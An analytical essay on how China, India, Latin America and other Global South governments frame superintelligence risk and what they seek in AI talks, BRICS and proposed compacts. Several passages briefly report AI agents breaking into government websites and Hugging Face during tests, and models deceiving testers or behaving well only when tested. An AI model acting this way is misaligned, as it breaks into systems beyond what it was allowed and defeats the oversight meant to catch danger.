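In September 2026 China's foreign ministry responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, that asked AI companies to slow down. Amodei predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Two days after the essay was published, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

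News reports give different impressions of what Guo was rejecting. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions only the call to slow down, so Guo seems to be dismissing fear of AI. A fuller Associated Press account, carried by the Los Angeles Times, adds that Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and that he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

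The charge of containment has some merit. Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Lizzi C. Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what such cooperation would look like if the United States also kept the best computing power from China. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would disadvantage China far more than the United States. Amodei could reply that a race between equals would be harder to slow because each side would fear falling behind.

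Like many African critics of the warnings, Global Times attacks the authority of the person giving the warning. Amodei's wish to hold China back gives Beijing a reason to distrust a remedy he designed, but not to dismiss the danger.

Asia Times reports that many Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that China was pulling ahead. Some pointed to the AI partnerships China had made in July with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. They expected more American controls and thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

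Neither the American nor the Chinese government wanted the slowdown, which put them closer to each other than to Amodei. Trump played down the idea the day before Guo spoke, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### One dialogue, two names

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the visit led to a more pragmatic approach to AI. Guo initially called the talks "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

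On 22 September, two days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Washington, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that he thought the English word "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese term, *rengong zhineng*, means roughly "intelligence made by people", so the same complaint hardly arises in Chinese.

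After the summit each government published its own account. Apart from the name, the passages on AI are almost the same.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
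| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. No such agreement appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). (The AI talks are the seventh of the eight, between joint action against drug traffickers and the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta.)

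Trump wrote online that Xi "seemed to like" his new name for AI, "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry's spokesperson said China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* printed the same reply without adding comment.

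Chinese officials respected the wording but went on saying "AI" themselves. Two days after the statement, Guo spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should keep the development of AI under human control and discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had meanwhile told an audience that he was establishing a dialogue with China "on SI".

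It is doubtful that both governments agreed on the term. Xi may have said something polite in private, but his officials did not change what they wrote or said in public.

### What the new name does to the old idea

Trump uses "super intelligence" so broadly that it includes even spam filters. If officials adopt his usage, they will need another term for the kind of machine that worries Bostrom, and a proposal to ban superintelligence might seem to cover translation software too.

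This confusion already appears in reporting by VOA, the American government's broadcaster. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for software that advises military commanders today. It also quotes an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. A member of Congress is quoted as wanting to ban "artificial superintelligence", but the article does not explain that she means something other than the commanders' software.

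Trump also used "super intelligence" as a positive term rather than a warning. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and he told the Shenzhen summit that super intelligence was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". He promised to block any "globalist regulation" of it.

Counting how often a government uses the word "superintelligence" is therefore now a bad way to measure its concern. Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control, but a count for late 2026 would make Washington look preoccupied with superintelligence and Beijing indifferent.

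The talks may still deal with loss of control. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent wanted to discuss the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups and how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control. In November he added that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These subjects are close to what people who fear superintelligence have asked governments to discuss.

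The results so far are modest. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the emergency channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement mentioning this. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

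### India puts innovation first

India's government is more relaxed about very advanced AI. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans hold the key to their own future. His reply is reassuring as a statement about responsibility, but it assumes that humans will still be in charge, which is what the people he mentioned doubt.

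In November 2025, India's electronics ministry published AI governance guidelines drafted by a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. One of the guidelines' seven principles puts responsible innovation before cautious restraint, other things being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

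The guidelines do list loss of control among the risks, alongside malicious use, bias and threats to national security. Their concern is systems that might disrupt public order and safety, which could include faulty traffic signals as well as a machine with its own goals. India also announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, while South Africa's government was still reconsidering such an institute in July 2026. An institute set up to work on deepfakes and bias could later test frontier models if it had the staff and access to the models.

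Some influential Indians see no need to compete at the frontier. Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the software company Infosys, has argued that American companies can spend their billions on the largest models while India becomes the best place to use them. This would save money, but it would leave India dependent on foreign companies for the systems that matter most to its safety. Abungu, Malonza and Adan, however, saw India's supercomputers as giving it some power over how others train models.

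It is harder to tell how Indian researchers disagree about the risk of human extinction. The government's guidelines give the view of an official committee, and international surveys conflict on whether the Indian public is relaxed or worried. Neither can replace a study of what Indian computer scientists think.

### Data and dependence in Latin America

In Latin America the most developed political argument about AI concerns rights and dependence. Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The Senate's version sorts AI systems by the risk of how they are used. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by the state, and put duties on the makers and users of other systems, such as software that screens job applicants. People affected by those systems could ask for an explanation and challenge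 the result.

The senators also included duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, but they defined these risks mainly by their effects on people's rights. The bill does not regulate superintelligence as such. Some of its duties could still help, since a company that must assess a model before release might discover dangerous behaviour the senators had not anticipated.

Researchers in the region often describe their position as data colonialism. Nick Couldry and the Mexican-born scholar Ulises Mejias set out the idea in 2019. They argue that companies now take data from people's everyday lives as colonial powers once took land and labour, as if it were free for the taking. The companies then sell services based on the data back to the same people, which makes those people more dependent on them. Birhane and Adams make similar arguments about Africa.

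One practical response is Latam-GPT, a language model project led by Chile's national AI centre, with partners in other Latin American countries. The model should represent the region's languages and history better than American models do. But its makers have far less computing power than OpenAI, so they cannot expect it to match frontier models in general ability.

The word "superintelligence" appears in Latin American news, though sometimes only as a translation. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, an article in the Brazilian news magazine *Veja* about the Shenzhen meeting, puts *superinteligência* in quotation marks and explains that it is Trump's preferred term for AI. A Brazilian reader who first saw the word there would have no reason to connect it with a machine beyond human control.

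The Veja article still describes the danger, but in other terms. It discusses AI agents that act without supervision and mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and American government websites. African newspapers also wrote more concretely about loss of control once they had real incidents to report. One article about foreign leaders is weak evidence of how Brazilians discuss the subject, and no evidence of how people in Mexico or Argentina do. A small Spanish-speaking research group, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, studies global catastrophic risks, including AI, so the concern has at least some supporters in the region.

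### Is it a matter of distance?

The simplest explanation for these differences is that countries talk about superintelligence when they are close to building it. China fits this well, since its companies compete near the frontier and its official experts write about loss of control. India and Brazil are further away, and their governments discuss it less.

But distance does not explain the position of the United States, where the Trump administration governs the companies with the strongest models and the president calls the danger small. It also does not explain the views of researchers in the ILINA group, who have written about misalignment in far more detail than most governments have, though many of them come from African countries with no frontier laboratory. Distance probably affects what a government can do about superintelligence more than whether people in the country worry about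 it.

Research ties better explain the researchers' views. Yao and Zhang have worked with Western scientists for decades, and ILINA's coordinator is affiliated with a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Their views are still their own, but people who read the same papers and attend the same meetings tend to discuss the same dangers, wherever they live.

A state's ambitions for AI can give it reasons both for and against caution. China's leaders want AI throughout the economy, so they have reason to insist that it stay controllable, but they also want to catch up with the United States, so they have reason to refuse a slowdown. Indian officials want growth, which seems to have made them wary of restraint without leading them to say much about control. To predict how a government will talk about the danger, we therefore need to know not only its ambitions but also whether it expects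 to build the most capable systems or buy them.

Colonial history helps explain the terms in which people object. Critics in Brazil and Kenya speak of extraction, while Chinese editors speak of containment, a term with a Cold War history. India was also a colony, but its official guidelines put innovation first. Governments choose which historical comparisons to use according to their current aims.

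Three countries and a region are too few to separate these causes, especially since so much of the evidence comes from governments. India could provide a better test if an Indian company built a frontier model. If the ministry's next guidelines then covered loss of control in much more detail, distance would look more important than it does now, because India's colonial past and its scientists' foreign ties would not have changed.

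## What have Global South governments asked for in international talks on advanced AI?

In international talks, governments in the Global South have mostly asked for access to AI and a share in making the rules. They have rarely asked for limits on the most dangerous systems, though South Africa's president did so in September 2026. Speeches and declarations often combine these demands, but a government can win one without the others. For example, a country's citizens could have access to every new model while their government has no say in how companies test them, and a government with a vote on the rules could use it to oppose all limits.

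### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park made frontier AI safety a subject for diplomats. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the meeting was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, AI companies' stated aim of building AGI. The United Nations, the G20 and other bodies were already discussing AI's wider effects and how to share its benefits.

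Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed from Africa, and Brazil and Chile from Latin America. The Asian signatories included China, India, Indonesia and the Philippines. The three African governments signed eight months before the African Union's strategy mentioned existential risk. The declaration was not binding, and most African governments, including South Africa's, did not sign it.

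Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title, calling it the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India co-chaired the Paris meeting with France before hosting its own, but the shift away from safety may not have come from the Global South. *From Global Governance to Nationalism* describes the United States and Britain as having turned by the Paris meeting from leading the safety talks towards national security and domestic law. China launched an AI safety institute just before that meeting and said it was ready to cooperate.

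South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) points out that the New Delhi summit was the first of its kind in the Global South. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, thinks the summit showed how developing countries' needs could come first. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that the resulting declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", and voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation. One objective is to spread access to "compute", the processing power that AI needs.

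Supporters of the New Delhi Declaration cite its number of signatories. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, News On AIR, put the number at 88 on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. Both figures include countries and international organisations. The principles are voluntary, so governments could sign without giving anything up, which partly explains why so many signatories could agree.

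### Kenya in the network

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Kenya is the only African member.

Orembo argues that governments outside the network miss a chance to test the foreign systems their citizens will use. The institutes examine models under voluntary arrangements with the companies, so even members depend on the companies' goodwill. Membership also doesn't provide specialists or computers. Kenya's Communications Authority runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial for new AI products, which may suit a bank's chatbot but is a poor way to examine a frontier model that might deceive its testers.

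Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said on a panel at the New Delhi summit that some scientists should study rogue AI, but that the real existential threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and human agency, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). So the African government closest to the testing network does not put loss of control first. Thigo was proposing a division of labour, though, and did not call the danger imaginary. An institute that learned to test whether models deceive people would also be better at finding election disinformation.

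Thigo wanted African scientists to have access to models for safety research. He also wanted governments to use the companies' wish for African customers as leverage for better terms, including safety tests and audits in purchase contracts. He urged African countries to "stop competing" with one another over data centres. He complained that many governments think "AI is ChatGPT".

On the same panel, Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, described another gap. Governments need a record of AI harms before they can regulate them, but databases of AI incidents cover Africa so badly that a search for "Africa" led her to material on African Americans.

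### Three complaints in Geneva

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Member states designed it as a yearly forum without negotiations that ends in a summary by its co-chairs, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. Delegates could therefore make demands there but not make them binding. Member states also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to produce a yearly report, but limited it to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons.

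In the safety session, scientists warned that frontier models had proved able to deceive people, and one group of governments asked for compatible national rules. Most Global South governments talked about power and capacity. Orembo interpreted this as a dispute over who defines a safety problem. A delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

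Pakistan objects to who writes the standards, though a standard can be sound even if only a few countries wrote it. South Africa's complaint is about their content, and resembles the portability gap that Ireri's group describes.

Costa Rica's point, the most interesting of the three, is that whoever owns the computers chooses the tests that produce the evidence regulators act on. If nobody with a data centre thought to test for a danger, it would appear not to exist. The scientific panel gave this some support in its preliminary report, warning that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. But missing evidence could hide a very large danger as easily as a local one, so Costa Rica's point is not a reason to dismiss warnings about loss of control.

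None of these remarks, as Orembo reports them, asked for a limit on what a frontier laboratory may build.

### Ramaphosa asks for inspectors

BRICS began as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and now includes Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia among others. In July 2025 its leaders signed a statement on AI that stressed access. According to Maiva D'Auria's summary on the group's Brazilian website, all countries, whatever their stage of development, have the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. At their next summit, in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, the leaders promised to implement the statement.

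In the main paragraph on AI in their 2026 declaration, BRICS leaders asked for more accessible AI, lower energy use and cooperation in "mitigating potential risks", as quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They named familiar digital dangers, such as cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes. They also wanted developing countries to have a greater part in global decisions and more senior posts at the United Nations, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

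Elsewhere, the declaration presents AI mostly as an industrial tool. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) lists passages on power grids, banking and patents. Another passage praises a centre that helps manufacturers adopt "Industry 4.0", a concept closely related to the 4IR.

Cyril Ramaphosa, who had chaired South Africa's 4IR commission, went much further the day after the leaders adopted the declaration. In *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa*, he told other leaders to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems, who he said were warning of cyberattacks, biological weapons and, ultimately, systems that people may find difficult to control.

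He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and safeguards would become stronger as models became more capable. He also asked for both principles of human control and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

Ramaphosa cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic by name in agreeing that AI companies should face outside checks, audits and government authority, as airlines and drug companies do. Within days, China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay with talk of "fear-mongering". Ramaphosa endorsed Amodei's inspections but did not mention a slowdown or keeping chips from China, so his position is closer to China's than it first appears. ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* reports that he also supported Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS "AI ecosystem".

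Ramaphosa did not explain in his speech who would run the evaluations or how evaluators would get access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic are outside BRICS and could refuse. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so evaluators could start with those without asking permission. But China is the group's most powerful member and might object to unfavorable findings about its companies' models.

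*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that such inspectors could still matter, because it is hard to see how an AI system reaches its results and the great powers therefore can't verify each other's claims about their systems. Influence then passes to whoever runs trusted audits and certificates, which could be a technically capable middle power such as South Korea. South Africa would have to earn the same trust, and it withdrew its AI policy this year because it contained invented references.

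### A compact for the buyers

Whether a country should regulate technology it doesn't make is disputed. At a town hall during a United Nations General Assembly, Nthanda Maduwi, who runs a foundation, warned against rushing to regulate "what we have not created or do not understand". Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, replied that a country needs regulation precisely because its tools come from outside, according to the United Nations' *Africa and Artificial Intelligence*.

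*The Essential Convergence* (2026), from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, turns the minister's position into a plan. It argues that most AI rules apply to the supply side, meaning the companies that build the models and the data centres that run them. Those rules depend on a few governments, chiefly in Washington and Beijing. The paper proposes "demand-side governance", which would apply where people use AI. An importing country could refuse any system without a risk assessment, a safety certificate or insurance, regardless of who built it.

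The group accepts the existential-risk narrative in full. It names offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control as the extreme risks. For these alone it proposes a Global Compact with five parts, which Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes:

- an accord against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control for good
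- common standards for identifying and managing the risks
- an exchange for reports of accidents and near misses
- an international insurance facility
- a "two-key" rule under which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from both the developer and an independent body before release

Serious incidents would have to be reported within about 72 hours, and extra safeguards would apply to models whose training took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, The Free Press Journal reports. South Africa's best computer performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, according to Peter Bruce's column. Running nonstop at full speed, it would take about 3,200 years to reach the lower threshold, so the safeguards would not affect African developers for now. The threshold might also become outdated quickly. If better methods each year halved the computation needed to train a model, one that takes 10²⁶ calculations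 today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years and fall below the threshold.

The think tank begins its argument for acting under uncertainty with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists had considered beforehand whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and the think tank asks whether anyone should tolerate any risk to civilisation. But the physicists judged the risk vanishingly small and the test went ahead, so the example supports careful checking more than zero tolerance.

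The report also offers a more usable standard, which would require developers to show that dangerous effects die out faster than they spread. As in an epidemic, this depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If the number is one-half, one failure leads to two in total, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). At nine-tenths the total is ten, and at one or more there is no limit. But nobody knows how to measure this number for a machine that behaves well whenever it is being tested.

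Insurance is the oddest part of the plan. An insurer that had to pay for a cyberattack would demand better safety from the developer, but it could not pay for human extinction, which would leave no one to compensate.

The Compact is partly a Western product. Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) says that since January 2025 the group has steered its work on extreme AI risks jointly with the Future of Life Institute, the American organisation that wrote the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The emphasis on importing countries is still unusual in Western proposals, and panellists from India, China, South Africa and the African Union discussed it at the launch in Geneva.

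*New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (ICT4Peace, 2026) describes governments as already converging, with the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa among those adopting complementary approaches to severe risks. This overstates what several of them have done. South Africa has no AI policy in force, and Brazil's AI bill concentrates on rights. By the report's own account, some countries avoid any discussion of extreme risks, because perceptions vary with how developed their AI industries are.

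### How much power do buyers have?

A hypothetical example shows why Thigo wants African governments to stop competing and why the Compact depends on common standards. Suppose a safety test would cost a company $50 million, and the company expects $10 million in profit from each of ten countries. If only one country demands the test, the company can save money by leaving. If all ten demand the same test and accept a single result, leaving would cost the company $100 million, so it pays for the test.

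If the ten countries demanded that the company abandon a new model worth $10 billion to it, they could not win, because their combined business is worth only $100 million. Buyers acting together could plausibly obtain tests, audits and incident reports, but they could not stop anybody from building a superintelligence.

Market rules would also come too late for some dangers. ITWeb reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and that one of the models involved had not been released. A Kenyan purchasing rule could not have applied to that model. The two-key rule has the same gap, since it governs a model's release and a system might escape control before then.

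Companies and their home governments can also put pressure on the buyers. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* points out that many of these countries rent the machines that AI runs on. The United States has about three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI, and American companies control nearly two-thirds of the cloud market. A ministry that threatens to shut out one of these companies may be storing its own records on that company's computers.

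SAIIA, a South African foreign policy institute, concludes that BRICS members regulate AI too differently to adopt common rules but could bargain together. It wants them to use their development bank to pay for shared computing and collective access to chips. Electricity supply limits this plan. In May 2026 Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre that would have used a third of the country's generating capacity.

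Minerals look like a better source of leverage. ICT4Peace reports that panellists at the Geneva launch discussed using them, along with procurement and market size, to get fair deals and keep out dangerous models. Hlophe had made a similar proposal in South Africa. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and Indonesia more than 45% of its nickel, according to CITP, a British centre for research on trade policy. But China processes nearly 90% of rare earths and refines 65–70% of all cobalt, so if Congo stopped selling ore, it would affect Chinese refineries long before it affected OpenAI.

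Minerals can give a country power when it controls the processing. Eco-Business' *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean* explains that the United States learned how much it depended on Chinese rare earths when China restricted exports in response to American tariffs. In New Delhi, Ramaphosa asked for producing countries to process their minerals at home, for the sake of jobs and growth. Doing so would also strengthen their position in any later negotiations over AI.

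The choice of mineral matters too. High-tech industries depend on gallium, germanium, tantalum and platinum-group metals, among others, according to the International Energy Agency. South Africa is the largest producer of platinum, which electronics makers need. But most of BRICS's influence over mineral supplies comes from China. A coalition that relied on that influence would need the consent of China, one of the two countries whose laboratories it most wanted to restrain.

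### Where the demands conflict

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes the plainest demand for a limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories include the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had given similar warnings. People sign as individuals, so their signatures do not commit any government. The statement also does not specify which public has to agree, and Americans alone could hardly consent on behalf of Kenyans.

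The table compares it with the other proposals.

| | Access to AI | A share in the rules | Limits on dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS declaration, 2026 | Wider access to AI resources | A greater part for developing countries in global decisions | A general wish to mitigate risks |
| Ramaphosa | Investment in developing countries' own AI | A BRICS mechanism to evaluate AI | Human control, incident reports, safeguards that rise with capability |
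| Global Compact | Not a main aim | Importing countries set conditions of sale | An accord against the worst systems, and two approvals before release |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not a demand | Public support before any ban ends | A ban until the conditions are met |

Calls for access to AI and calls for limits on it conflict most directly over open models. SAIIA observes that nobody in Washington can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, and gives this as one reason Malaysia built its national programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But nobody could recall the model if it later turned out to be dangerous. A rule against publishing the most capable models would protect Malaysia from that danger but leave it dependent on companies that can cut it off.

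Limits can also preserve inequality between countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep weapons that it forbids to others, and India never signed it. Governments would probably see the same unfairness in an AI treaty that let existing laboratories keep their models but stopped newcomers. Ramaphosa's request for investment "simultaneous" with safeguards makes sense as a response to this, though his speech did not say who would pay. Investment in computing power in more places might also eventually lead to more laboratories to inspect.

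Giving Global South governments a larger say in the rules can also weaken the limits on advanced AI. BRICS works by consensus, so its members could agree on rules for deepfakes far more easily than on inspections of a Chinese laboratory. A few powerful states could agree faster, as the United States and China have tried to in their own talks, but other countries would then have to live with rules they had no part in writing.

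Relying on others for access to AI can also make a government less independent in negotiations over the rules. A minister who needs cheap models, for example, may find it hard to criticise the supplier's safety record later. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil and South Africa, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed and which is based in Shanghai. The United States did not take part. An essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute argues that states with little capacity now have to choose among blocs, and that joining any bloc lends legitimacy to its rules.

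The three demands conflict least over independent testing. Fudan University researchers in Shanghai argue that adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models and regulate what they buy. Evaluators need access to the models to test them. Their findings give a government something to contribute when others write the rules, and a failed test is a reason to keep a system off the market. China will chair BRICS in 2027, the year before South Africa hosts the summit, so it will have the first chance to act on Ramaphosa's proposal or let it drop.
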